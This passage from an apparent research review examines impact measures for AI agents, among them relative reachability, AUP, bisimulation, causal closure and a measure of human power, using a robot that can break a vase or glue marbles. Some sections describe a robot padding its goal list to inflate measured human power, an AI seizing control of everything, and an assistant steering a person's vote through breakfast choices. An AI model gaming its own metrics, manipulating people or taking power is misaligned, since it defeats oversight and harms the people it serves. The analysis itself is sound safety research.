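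Reachability of single macrostates does not carry over in this way, because the refinement splits "the state with an intact vase", which was one entry in the average, into four. A designer can keep the original entry by asking whether the robot can reach any of the four macrostates with an intact vase. If every original entry is kept this way, relative reachability has the same value as it had over R.

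The losses below compare the two descriptions, using scaled penalties for attainable utility and undiscounted reachability:

| Measure | Breaking, under R | Gluing, under R | Breaking, with four arrangements | Gluing, with four arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, new random goals for each description | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Attainable utility, random goals defined over R | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
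| Reachability of single macrostates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reachability of the sets defined by R | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the goals or sets come from R, the robot glues the marbles under both descriptions. Otherwise, it glues the marbles under the coarser description and breaks the vase under the finer one.

Fixing the goals over some other compatible representation would keep them well defined when states are split further, but not when states are merged. For example, a goal that rewards green vases more than blue ones can't be expressed in a representation that ignores colour. The value is the same under every compatible representation only if the coarsest one can express the goals, which is why R has a special role.

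R depends on the true reward function, which is a problem because a designer who could write that function down could give it to the robot.

Finding R takes less knowledge than this suggests. The designer has to know which differences matter, but not how much they matter or which side of each is better. In the room, the designer only needs to know that the owner cares whether the vase is intact. Random goals over R would protect the vase even if the designer didn't know whether the owner loved or hated it.

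But if we guess a partition coarser than R, some differences in value are left unprotected, and if we guess a finer one, drawing random goals over it brings back the dilution.

R may also be too coarse for people who could change their minds. Suppose the owner currently values a piano and a cello equally and has room for only one. The two outcomes have the same true reward, so R merges them, and a robot that permanently replaces one with the other incurs no penalty. That is fine as long as the owner stays indifferent, but an owner who later takes up the cello might wish the robot had kept both possibilities open.

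R can't always serve as the robot's model of the world. In the example of the robot that wants to go to bed, every action in the hallway earns 0 whether the light is on or off. R therefore merges the two hallway states, which violates the Markov condition. The robot has to plan with a finer description and use R only to define what it is planning for.

### Merging states that behave alike

Since R depends on knowledge that designers lack, it would be convenient if the behaviour of the world could determine which states to merge. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied such mergers under the name of state abstraction, mostly to make planning faster. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier proposals into five types. From finest to coarsest, these merge two states only if:

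- every action has the same reward in both and leads to each merged group with the same probability;
- every action has the same value in both, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
- every action has the same value in both, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards;
- the same action is best in both and has the same value;
- the same action is best in both.

All five refer to rewards, directly or through values and best actions. The first, known as bisimulation, comes closest to relying on the dynamics alone. Dean and Givan (1997) gave an algorithm for it in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*. The algorithm starts from any partition of the states and looks for a group whose members differ in their probability of moving into some group under some action. It splits that group and repeats until no such group is left. The result is the coarsest refinement of the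 starting partition in which members of the same group do not differ in this way.

For the robot that wants to go to bed, grouping states by reward first gives three groups: the lit bedroom, the dark bedroom and the hallway. Moving from the hallway leads to the lit bedroom if the light is on and to the dark bedroom if it is off, so the algorithm splits the hallway in two. All four original states are then separate, and the algorithm stops. The split fixes the problem with R as a model of the world.

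In the room with the vase, suppose again that only the vase affects the reward. The algorithm starts with two groups, intact and broken. Moving or gluing the marbles never changes which group the room is in, and breaking the vase always moves the room from intact to broken, so the algorithm splits neither group. It correctly leaves the marbles out of the description, but only because the designer supplied a reward that ignores them.

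Suppose the designer doesn't know the reward and enters the same number for every state. The algorithm then starts with a single group that contains every state. Every action leads from this group back into it with probability 1, so all its members behave alike and the algorithm stops immediately, leaving the whole world as one macrostate. With only one macrostate, relative reachability and empowerment can't detect a loss, and every random goal is always fully achieved, so none of these measures penalizes the robot for breaking things.

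The same collapse affects a graded version of bisimulation, which measures how differently two states behave. The distance between states s and t satisfies

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ × W(s, t, a) ],

where W is the average distance between the states that can follow s and those that can follow t, when paired up so as to make this average as small as possible. If the reward is constant, the first term is always zero. All distances then come from other distances, and the only solution is that every distance is zero.

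In practice, agents that learn from images can fail to tell states apart. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that train a neural network to give states similar representations if their bisimulation distance is small. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that if the reward is always zero, the training objective has a solution that gives every state the same representation. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) also links this collapse to rewards that are rare or vary little, and finds that one well-known method struggled at every level of reward sparsity tested.

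One way to prevent the collapse, used in the 2021 paper, is to train the representation so that the agent's action can be inferred from one observation and the next. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference between actual rewards with a difference between rewards sampled from a learned predictor, and proves that states without reward then stay apart on average. Both methods are useful for an agent that has a task and will eventually find its reward, but neither helps much in deciding what should count as an option. A representation from which the robot's actions can be inferred has to record changes in the marbles as well as the vase, and keeping states apart on average does not ensure that the distances reflect anything people care about.

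Exact merging is also of limited use in realistic settings because, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, it treats only identical situations as equivalent. For instance, it can't merge two situations if the vase in one is slightly thinner and so breaks slightly more easily. Merging situations that behave almost alike solves this, but somebody has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

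### Descriptions that predict their own future

A designer could drop rewards and require only that the grouping of states satisfy lumpability. A Markov process is lumpable under a given grouping of its states if the groups also form a Markov process, meaning that the current group is enough to predict the next one.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, develop this idea into a general theory of levels of description. They illustrate it with a computer that runs the command c = a + b. The new value of c depends on the values of a and b, and not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors, so a description in terms of the variables is self-contained. In general, let X be a detailed process and Z a coarser one computed from it. Z is informationally closed if

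I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information. Someone who knows every detail of the past can then predict the future of Z no better than someone who knows only the past of Z.

Causal closure is the corresponding idea for interventions. It requires that every past difference that affects the future of Z be visible in Z itself, so that nobody has to check the finer details to know what an intervention on Z will do. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent. (The causal reading assumes that X leaves nothing relevant out.)

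Closure excludes many descriptions. The four states of the robot that wants to go to bed can be grouped in 15 ways. If flipping the switch works only in the hallway and sleeping changes nothing, only three of the 15 groupings predict their own future under every action:

- all four states separate;
- two groups, bedroom and hallway, with the light ignored;
- one group that contains everything.

Grouping by the light alone fails, because whether flipping the switch changes the light depends on where the robot is.

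The remaining three representations still differ in what counts as a loss. Suppose the robot could burn out the bulb, leaving the house dark for good. With all four states separate, relative reachability gives this a loss of 1/2. With the light ignored, or with only one group, the loss is zero.

Rosas and colleagues show that this is typical. The closed descriptions of a system form a lattice, ordered from the most detailed description to one with a single state. Requiring closure reduces the number of candidates, often greatly, but these two extremes always remain, and there may be many others between them.

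Closure rules out almost no descriptions of the marbles. Finer detail about loose marbles doesn't help predict where a command will put them, so under any grouping of the arrangements, the current group and the command are enough to predict the next group, as long as the description also records whether the marbles are glued. Ten arrangements can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and all of them pass this test, including groupings no person would think of. A description that includes the marbles but leaves out the vase is also closed, because the two behave independently.

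Rosas and colleagues recognise that closure alone admits too many descriptions. Pure noise passes the test because knowing more detail doesn't help to predict it. If a system contains two exact copies of the same process, each copy also passes as a separate level. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare descriptions by the computations they carry out, which makes pure noise equivalent to a one-state description and treats the two copies as one. This removes some spurious distinctions, but the resulting lattice still runs from the full detail of the system to a single state.

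They also mention a practical reason to prefer some levels to others. It is much easier to raise the temperature of a glass of water than to change the momentum of one particular molecule in it. If options were restricted to differences that an agent can easily control, a robot would not have to preserve the positions of air molecules. This restriction would not settle the choice between the vase and the marbles, because moving a marble is easier than mending a vase.

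## Counting human goals instead of states

Splitting states doesn't change the meaning of goals fixed in advance, so a count of goals is more stable than a count of states. Several proposals count goals, either for the agent or for the people around it. They all need a list of goals, and the measured loss from breaking a vase can depend on that list as much as it depended on the choice of states.

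### Future tasks and other people's values

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Apart from a factor for the chance that the current task is over, their agent receives an extra reward of

β Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s),

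where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s, and β sets the weight of future tasks. An agent that breaks the vase loses the reward for every task that needs it, such as putting flowers in it. The researchers cap the credit for each task at what the agent could have achieved after following a default policy, such as doing nothing, which serves the same purpose as the inaction baseline in relative reachability.

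Each task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal, so F(i) = 1/|S|. If each action always has the same result in a given state, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so in the room with the vase and the marbles, the agent would break the vase whenever m is greater than 2. The method improves on relative reachability by making F an explicit belief about what people will want, which a designer could replace with a better one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning F from human feedback but leave that to later work.

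Tests of the method used puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can push boxes into places where they get stuck. With two boxes, an agent rewarded for reversibility got both stuck, while an agent rewarded for future tasks got neither stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural network's approximation left about one box stuck on average.

The agent itself would perform all of these tasks, so they may not protect things that only people can use. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state that is good for others. It gives the agent a probability distribution over value functions, each of which maps a state to the total reward someone else could expect from it.

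In one test, two agents share a workshop that has a single key. If the first agent is indifferent to the other, it leaves with the key, and the other agent can't finish its work and scores −123. If the first agent gives the other's reward a weight of just over 0.011, it returns the key on its way out, which lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the other agent's score to −33.

Splitting a state into several doesn't change a value function, just as it doesn't change a goal. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions. They also point out that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes their values hard to add up.

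### Power as the number of goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem of scale by measuring probabilities instead of rewards. They treat a goal g as a set of states, namely those in which the thing a person wants is true. "The vase is intact" is the set of all m states with an intact vase. A person's capability for g is the discounted probability that they reach this set if they try:

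- C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g;
- C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] if it isn't, where s′ is the next state;
- C(s, g) = 0 if the world has ended in a state outside g.

The robot uses a model of how the person would act under each possible goal, including the mistakes they would make. The person's power is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

summed over all the goals on the list. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, just as an agent with k certain outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment.

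A larger exponent ζ gives reliable control more weight. When ζ = 1, a choice between two certain outcomes and a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results are both worth 1 bit. When ζ = 2, the first choice is still worth 1 bit, but the second is worth 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 because complete control over k outcomes is then worth log₂ k bits, and leaving the outcome entirely to chance is worth −log₂ k bits.

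They derive the formula from seven axioms. One is neutrality, which requires that power depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Another requires that power rise whenever any goal becomes more attainable. These two axioms apply equal treatment and sensitivity to number to goals instead of macrostates, so splitting a goal can change a person's power.

The main condition on the list itself is coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. At least one goal is then already met in every state, so power can't be negative. But a list whose only entry is "anything at all" satisfies coverage. So does a list with only "marbles tidy" and "marbles untidy", under which breaking the vase carries no penalty.

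Because the measure allows for mistakes, more options can also mean less power. Suppose a person faces k options, each of which attains a different goal, and is e^β times as likely to pick the one they want as any particular other one. Power is highest when k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 1,000 options it falls to −1.4 bits, since the person would pick the right one only 2% of the time. Power can be negative here because none of the goals is true before the choice. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could, but under Heitzig and Potham's measure, dividing a choice more finely can lower the score as well as raise it.

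### Scoring the room with goals

Suppose the room's owner can do anything the robot can, never makes mistakes and doesn't mind waiting, so that γ = 1. Half of the marble arrangements count as tidy. The list has four goals: vase kept, vase gone, marbles tidy and marbles untidy.

At the start the owner can attain all four goals, so they have 2 bits of power. Breaking the vase rules out "vase kept". Gluing the marbles rules out "tidy" or "untidy", whichever isn't true at the time. Either shortcut leaves three goals, so power falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. These numbers would stay the same if the designer cut every floor square into four, whereas under relative reachability and empowerment that change would make gluing look worse.

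The tie depends on the list, however. The table below uses ten marble arrangements and gives the results in bits:

| Goals on the list | Power at the start | Loss from breaking the vase | Loss from gluing the marbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four goals | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| The four, plus one for each marble arrangement | 3.81 | 0.11 | 1.81 |
| The four, plus ten for different flowers in the vase | 3.81 | 2.22 | 0.11 |
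| Each single state | 4.32 | 1.00 | 3.32 |
| Every non-empty set of states | 20.00 | 0.001 | 0.42 |

Adding ten goals about marble patterns makes breaking the vase the better shortcut, while adding ten goals about flowers, in a room whose description includes flowers, makes gluing the marbles better. Both lists satisfy coverage, and neutrality gives no reason to prefer either.

A designer might try to avoid this choice by counting every possible goal. Heitzig and Potham say they want to measure the capability to bring about "any possible conditions a human might happen to desire". Read literally, this makes every non-empty set of states a goal. With ten arrangements, the room has 20 states and therefore 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 goals.

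Breaking the vase then leaves nearly all of the owner's goals attainable. A typical goal is a random-looking collection of about ten states, and it almost always contains at least one state with a broken vase. Breaking the vase rules out only the 1,023 goals that consist entirely of states with an intact vase. Gluing the marbles leaves just two states within reach and rules out 262,143 goals, about a quarter of the total. As m grows, the loss from gluing stays at about 0.42 bits, while the loss from breaking the vase shrinks towards zero even faster than it did under attainable utility with random goals.

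Heitzig and Potham also mention a middle way, in which the robot learns how likely people are to have each goal and weights the sum accordingly. Suppose the vase goals and the marble goals each had half the total weight, with the vase's half split equally between "kept" and "gone". Breaking the vase would then lose 0.42 bits however many marble patterns were on the list, and the loss from gluing the marbles could never exceed 1 bit. This improves on an unweighted sum, but it drops neutrality, and the weights have to come from knowledge of what people want.

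### Letting the states supply the goals

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a separate list of goals can be misspecified or manipulated, partly because it may divide some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest instead deriving the list from the state space by making each state a goal.

A year earlier, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had advised against this in a footnote to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, writing that single-state goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". The room example shows this problem. If each state is a goal, the owner's power and both losses are the same as for empowerment, so the robot again breaks the vase once m is greater than 2.

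If the world can reach the same state by different routes, the alternative changes slightly, and each goal becomes a possible continuation of events from the present. This favours things that people can change again and again. Take m = 2, where gluing and breaking have tied under every measure so far. Suppose that at each of ten steps the owner can put the marbles in either arrangement and can also break the vase if it is still intact. Counting continuations of every length up to ten steps gives:

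| Situation | Possible continuations | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, marbles loose | 20,481 | 14.3 |
| Vase broken, marbles loose | 2,047 | 11.0 |
| Vase intact, marbles glued | 66 | 6.0 |

The loss is now 8.3 bits for gluing the marbles and 3.3 bits for breaking the vase. The marbles can move back and forth ten times, but the vase can break only once, so almost all continuations differ in how the marbles moved.

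The 2025 paper recommends broader goals. For example, the possible final states can be divided into groups, with each group counted as one goal, so that each course of events fulfils exactly one goal. This works well if the groups follow the distinctions people care about, but choosing such groups again requires finding the right partition of states, which neither the dynamics of the world nor a rule about prediction could determine.

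Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version of their measure in a small gridworld where a locked door blocks a simulated person's way. The robot counted every open cell as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without guessing which cell the person wanted to reach. This is good evidence that a robot can be useful without knowing anyone's goal. But every goal it counted was a location, so these goals would have given it no reason to avoid breaking a vase along the way.

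### Influence that serves no goal

Power and empowerment are close relatives, and a recent result connects them through a third quantity. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define goal revelation as the number of bits that an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

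B ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Realised influence is the information that the person's actual behaviour carries into what happens. It can't exceed empowerment, which is the most that any behaviour could carry. Empowerment here covers the whole course of events and allows for the person reacting along the way. Revelation can't exceed realised influence because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

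The lower limit B comes from power. If people usually attain the goal they pursue, and no course of events satisfies two goals, an observer can usually work out the goal from the result. With N equally likely goals, the observer is wrong with probability at most e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N, where I is the person's power. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this error rate into bits:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

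where h(e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability e. (The paper sets B to zero if guessing at random would do as well.) For example, someone who attains either of two goals 90% of the time reveals at least 0.53 bits.

The chain doesn't hold in reverse, because a person can have a lot of influence that serves no goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a robot that can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. One is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the person's four goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface lets the person go to any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or stay where they are, which gives 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits.

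A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore offers the switches, which leave the person unable to attain any of the four goals. This preference gets stronger as the board gets larger. Measuring power over the four goals ranks the interfaces correctly, but only because the list of goals leaves out the switches. If every continuation counted as a goal, as in Heitzig and Potham's alternative, the board would have 585 continuations and the useful interface 28, so the board would rank higher, at 9.2 bits to 4.8.

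Goal revelation fails in a different way. Suppose an interface gives the person what they want 90% of the time, and someone rewires it so that each of two goals produces the other's result. An observer who knows about the rewiring learns just as much about the person's goal from the outcome, 0.9 bits in the paper's example, but the person never gets what they want. The proof assumes that the person keeps acting as before, but a real owner whose robot scattered the marbles when told to tidy would probably soon learn to ask for the opposite.

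### Fifty thousand random states

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how often the measures disagree in environments that weren't designed to make them disagree. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person could choose among eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to attain the goal.

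The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the lower limit B was 0.274 bits. In these environments, ranking states by B gives the same order as ranking them by power.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation within an environment | Environments where both pick the same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
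| Goal revelation and power | 0.62 | 41.8% |

The paper's comparison to a coin flip understates this level of agreement, because two unrelated scores would pick the same one of 50 states only 2% of the time. The state with the most power also ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation, so a robot that maximised power would rarely choose a state that scored poorly for revelation.

But the set-up favours agreement between the measures, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Every outcome is a goal, so the person can't influence anything useless, such as marbles that no one cares about, and there is no switchboard to rewire. If each outcome came in 1,000 versions that the person could choose among, and the goals ignored the differences, empowerment would rise by about 10 bits and power would stay the same. The results are therefore better evidence that the measures differ even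 in favourable conditions than that empowerment is a safe substitute for power. Agreement also fell as the environments grew, with the rank correlation between empowerment and revelation dropping from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

Designers could also use the theory to monitor a system that people already use. A second lower limit on revelation can be calculated from just two figures in the system's records, which are how often people attain the goal they pursue and how many of the listed goals an average session satisfies. If the owner of the room always succeeds and every session satisfies two of the four goals, the limit is 1 bit. After either shortcut, the limit falls to 0.19 bits, a drop that would alert anyone monitoring it. If the list included only the two marble goals, the limit would stay at 1 bit when the vase broke.

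### Gaming the list of goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026) call for independent attempts to break their approach. They warn that training the robot's world model, choosing how fine-grained to make it and choosing the possible goals could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and goal sets.

A robot with an inaccurate model of people can underestimate the harm it does to them. Suppose the robot wrongly assumes that the owner could restore a broken vase nine times out of ten. With ζ = 2, it would calculate the owner's loss from breaking the vase as only 0.07 bits instead of 0.42.

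The list of goals allows larger errors. A robot that could influence its own list might break the vase, leaving three of the four original goals, and then add five goals about marble patterns. The owner's measured power would rise from 2 bits to 3. The list could also grow without any intent to deceive if designers draw it from a learned model of human goals, as Heitzig and Potham hope to do with language models. Further training could add the five patterns simply because the model had learned to tell them apart.

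Uneven lists could also distort how a robot treats different people. Heitzig and Potham want it to protect those with the least power, so they make a loss count for more if the person had little power to begin with. Under the setting they chose in 2025, if each goal is either certain or impossible, the robot tries to minimize a sum in which each person contributes 1 divided by the number of goals they can attain. Suppose two people live in identical rooms, but one has four goals listed and the other has 14. Taking away half of the attainable goals adds 1/4 to the sum for the first person and 1/14 for the second. The robot would count the same proportional loss 3.5 times as heavily for the person whose goals it described in less detail.

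Ruiz-Serra and colleagues agree that a robot that maximises power can game the choice of goals. They announce a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural change that would fix it, but the manuscript doesn't appear to be public yet. An obvious safeguard is to fix the list of goals before the robot starts learning and keep it out of the robot's control. This would stop the robot from padding the list, but the list would also leave out goals that people think of later. The robot would still need to know which states in its own model are ones where the vase is intact.

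## Do meaningful options require human concepts?

Every attempt so far to stop the marbles from outweighing the vase has needed help from someone who knows what people care about. In 2019, AI safety researchers debated online whether impact measures could work without that help. Impact measures are penalties, such as relative reachability and AUP, that discourage an agent from changing its environment too much.

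### Air molecules, weather and who is born

Daniel Filan, one of the researchers, started from physics. A computer that does anything important gives off heat, which moves the air around it and eventually changes the weather. People wait for its programs to finish, or take another road because it has redirected the traffic, and so they meet different people and have different children. If a measure compares complete physical descriptions of the world, almost any act makes an enormous difference.

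Suppose the robot's states are N microstates, and chaos soon makes the consequences of different acts diverge. If the robot does nothing, it can go on to reach k of these microstates. If it steps left, it disturbs the air and can reach only other microstates, so undiscounted relative reachability gives the step a loss of k/N. Breaking the vase puts the same k microstates out of reach, so it also has a loss of k/N, as does every other act.

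AUP with independent random rewards has the opposite problem. The best of k random rewards is typically within about 1/k of the best of another k. With k in the trillions, stepping left and breaking the vase both have a penalty of almost zero. Krakovna expected something similar in the 2019 debate, writing that random goals would mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules. Turner had already criticised measures based on the distance between states in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), arguing that random effects throughout the universe would dominate them.

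Filan concluded that impact measures would need a representation very close to the one people use to judge how good different worlds are. He suspected that getting this representation would take the same kind of human input as value learning, the attempt to have a machine learn what people want. Designers who had that input could use value learning instead of an impact measure. He called this an impression rather than a firm belief.

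Human concepts would remove the air molecules from the calculation, but not all the effects of chaos. Krakovna pointed out that people also distinguish between worlds where different children are born. They don't hold each other responsible for such differences because nobody can predict them. For example, people hold someone responsible for getting hit by a car after walking into a busy street, but not for getting hit by a falling brick.

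Ignoring butterfly effects (large consequences of tiny causes) in a measure is risky, because a system that predicts better than people do could use them to achieve its goals. On AXRP, Krakovna described an assistant that gives Charlie apricots for breakfast, although Charlie wants biscuits, because this will change how Charlie votes. She thought that rewarding systems for behaving in ways people can understand might discourage this, but didn't know whether it would work. Filan preferred to look inside the system for signs that it was deliberately steering something it should leave alone.

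Chaos is less of a problem if the goals are about ordinary objects. If one goal is to have an intact vase on the shelf, the robot can still achieve it after stepping left, even though every air molecule is in a different place, but not after breaking the only vase. Krakovna therefore expected chaos to be manageable once a designer had found goals that didn't depend mostly on irrelevant details.

### Values hidden in the categories

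Vaniver, a contributor to the debate, similarly took relative reachability to show how "value-laden" an ontology must be before statistics over its states mean anything. Vaniver saw some promise in this, because a designer could ask people how two scenarios differ, instead of which is better, and train an ontology on the answers. But Vaniver doubted that impact measures make alignment easier. Splitting a problem in two only helps if the parts can be solved separately, which isn't possible if an impact measure requires an understanding of human values.

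On AXRP, Krakovna retold an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which a robot might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool on its way past. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but if it is special in some way that matters to its owner, the robot has destroyed something valuable. The splash may look the same in both cases, so a measure needs some information about what people want from the water to distinguish them.

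Shah made the most general argument. In March 2019 he wrote that it is hard for an impact measure to have three properties at once:

- objectivity, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values;
- safety, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe;
- usefulness, meaning that the system can still do worthwhile things.

Shah had raised the problem earlier in a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner's original proposal for AUP. He noted that a penalty fixed at 1.01 for every action would satisfy all but one of Turner's conditions, but that an agent with that penalty might never do anything.

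Shah's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. People could have valued human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. An objective measure must give AlphaGo the same score whatever people value, so if it has to prevent catastrophes under every possible set of values, it must forbid AlphaGo in the actual world, along with almost everything else.

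This rules out complete neutrality, but it doesn't require a designer to know human values in full. To permit AlphaGo, it is enough to know that nobody considers losing a board game a catastrophe. The argument therefore leaves room for a measure that uses a little information about people.

### How much easier is a partition than a ranking?

Krakovna thought that neutrality mattered little in itself, and that the important question was whether designing the measure is easier than learning human values in general. Much of the work in designing the option measures is choosing which outcomes to treat as the same.

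Combinatorics gives one way to compare the two tasks. Suppose a person ranks ten outcomes, with ties allowed. The ranking consists of a partition, which groups tied outcomes together, and an order on the groups. Anyone who knows the ranking also knows the partition, so finding the partition can't require more information than finding the ranking.

| Number of groups | Possible partitions | Possible rankings |
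|---|---|---|
| 2 | 511 | 1,022 |
| 5 | 42,525 | 5,103,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 3,628,800 |
| Any number | 115,975 | 102,247,563 |

There are about 880 times as many rankings as partitions, but the gap is smaller in bits. Specifying one partition takes about 16.8 bits and specifying one ranking takes 26.6, so the partition accounts for nearly two-thirds of the information in the ranking. The proportion is about the same for 100 outcomes.

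If the person sorts the ten outcomes into only two groups, such as "vase intact" and "vase broken", almost all the difficulty lies in finding the partition. Identifying it among 511 partitions takes 9 bits, and learning which group the person prefers takes one more. The order matters more when the person makes many distinctions. If all ten outcomes differ in value, there is only one partition, and the whole difficulty lies in choosing among 3,628,800 orders.

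These figures treat every partition as equally likely, but in practice some are more likely than others. Most people would sooner group outcomes by whether the vase is broken than by whether the number of marbles in the left half of the room is odd. People often agree on which differences matter even when they disagree about which side is better. Two flatmates who argue about whether the window should be open both distinguish open from closed. A designer might therefore learn much of the partition from people's language and habits without resolving their disagreements. A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, which a full account of someone's values would have to include.

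Another possible advantage is that mistakes do less harm. In a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Matthew Barnett argued that maximising a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, whereas using slightly wrong auxiliary goals need not. Suppose a designer wrongly believes that the owner wants the vase broken. A robot told to satisfy the owner would break it, but a robot told to keep both outcomes possible would leave it alone.

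Barnett's argument works well for mistakes about which outcome is better, but less well for mistakes in the partition. In the room with two shortcuts, a designer who splits the marbles too finely gives the robot a reason to break the vase that it wouldn't have had without a penalty. Leaving out the vase has the same effect if the description includes the marbles. Partition errors are harmless only if protecting one thing never requires damaging another.

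### Turner's reply: impact as lost opportunity

Turner thought the debate had started from the wrong idea of impact. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argues that an event is a big deal to someone if it changes their ability to get what they want, and that physical changes matter only if they affect that ability. If stars that nobody could ever reach were rearranged, the state of the universe would change enormously, but nobody would lose anything. Someone who receives a $20,000 bonus feels the same about it whether or not they know what anything is made of.

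On this view, a person's ontology can be almost anything as long as it can represent what they care about. Turner excludes an ontology that puts the whole world into a single state. This requirement is close to the condition that made attainable utility independent of how states are split. But the examples use human goals, since the bonus feels important because it could pay for a house or a holiday. Turner's theory therefore makes the description of matter less important but still relies on concepts of what people want.

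AUP uses random goals in place of a person's own. Turner argued that the content of these goals hardly matters, because very different goals compete for the same resources. On AXRP, he gave the intuition that an agent that dies can achieve neither of two goals, while one that becomes faster can probably achieve both more easily. If he is right, penalizing an agent for changes in its ability to achieve random goals would also discourage it from taking power from people, whatever those people wanted.

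Whether this works for catastrophes can be checked with a simple model. Take a world of 100 objects, each with ten possible conditions. The robot controls two of them and the rest stay as they are. It could seize control of all 100, or it could break one of its own two objects, which would then be stuck in one condition. If travel time hardly matters, the scaled AUP penalties are:

| How random goals assign rewards | Seizing control of everything | Breaking one object |
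|---|---|---|
| One reward for each condition of each object, added up | 0.79 | 0.008 |
| A separate reward for each state of the world | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With rewards that add up over objects, the penalty for the takeover is 98 times the penalty for the breakage. The takeover penalty would be just as large if the list consisted of 100 objects nobody cared about, as long as the takeover covered them too. The content of each goal therefore makes almost no difference to whether the measure detects a takeover, which is a strong point in Turner's favour.

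But the penalties depend heavily on the form of the goals. When every state has its own random reward, the penalty for breaking one object is about eight times the penalty for taking over the world. A robot that can already reach 100 states can usually find one with a very high reward, so being able to reach more states adds little. Stronger discounting might change this result, since power can also let an agent reach its goals sooner. Even for takeovers, then, a designer should probably describe the world in terms of separate things.

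Some catastrophes don't involve a gain in power. Suppose a cleaning robot releases a gas that kills people but doesn't affect machines. If every auxiliary goal is about furniture and the robot can still move the furniture, it incurs no penalty. It would be penalized only if some auxiliary goals depended on people staying alive.

Turner's reply is weaker for small harms, as he largely accepted in 2021. Filan, the host of AXRP, asked him about a gas that can be described either by its temperature and pressure or by the position of every molecule. Turner didn't favour goals about either kind of variable, and said that auxiliary goals should have the same format as the task's reward, which would probably refer to objects. He agreed that for modest uses, such as protecting vases, AUP needs human values to determine what kinds of variables goals are about.

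He still thought that the main danger from the most powerful systems was loss of control rather than broken vases, but he had become less hopeful that impact measures would prevent it. A company could gain an advantage by allowing its system slightly more impact than its competitors allowed theirs, and eventually some company would allow too much. He was also inclined to doubt that there was a clean way to stop a goal-maximising system from seeking power.

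A measure that prevents only catastrophes would be of limited use anyway. Wei Dai, another participant in the 2019 debate, noted that nobody could safely give a system limited by such a measure an ordinary job, such as inventing a better widget, because it could still do a lot of lesser damage. People would have to reserve it for work important enough to justify that risk.

### The same dispute about freedom

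Philosophers and economists have disagreed in a similar way about whether anyone can measure a person's freedom without judging what the person is free to do. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor criticised theories that define freedom simply as the absence of interference by other people. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Most Londoners had to stop at lights every day, while only a minority worshipped in public. If we only count the acts restricted, Albania might be the freer country. Taylor regarded this as absurd, because worship matters to people in a way that driving through a junction without stopping does not.

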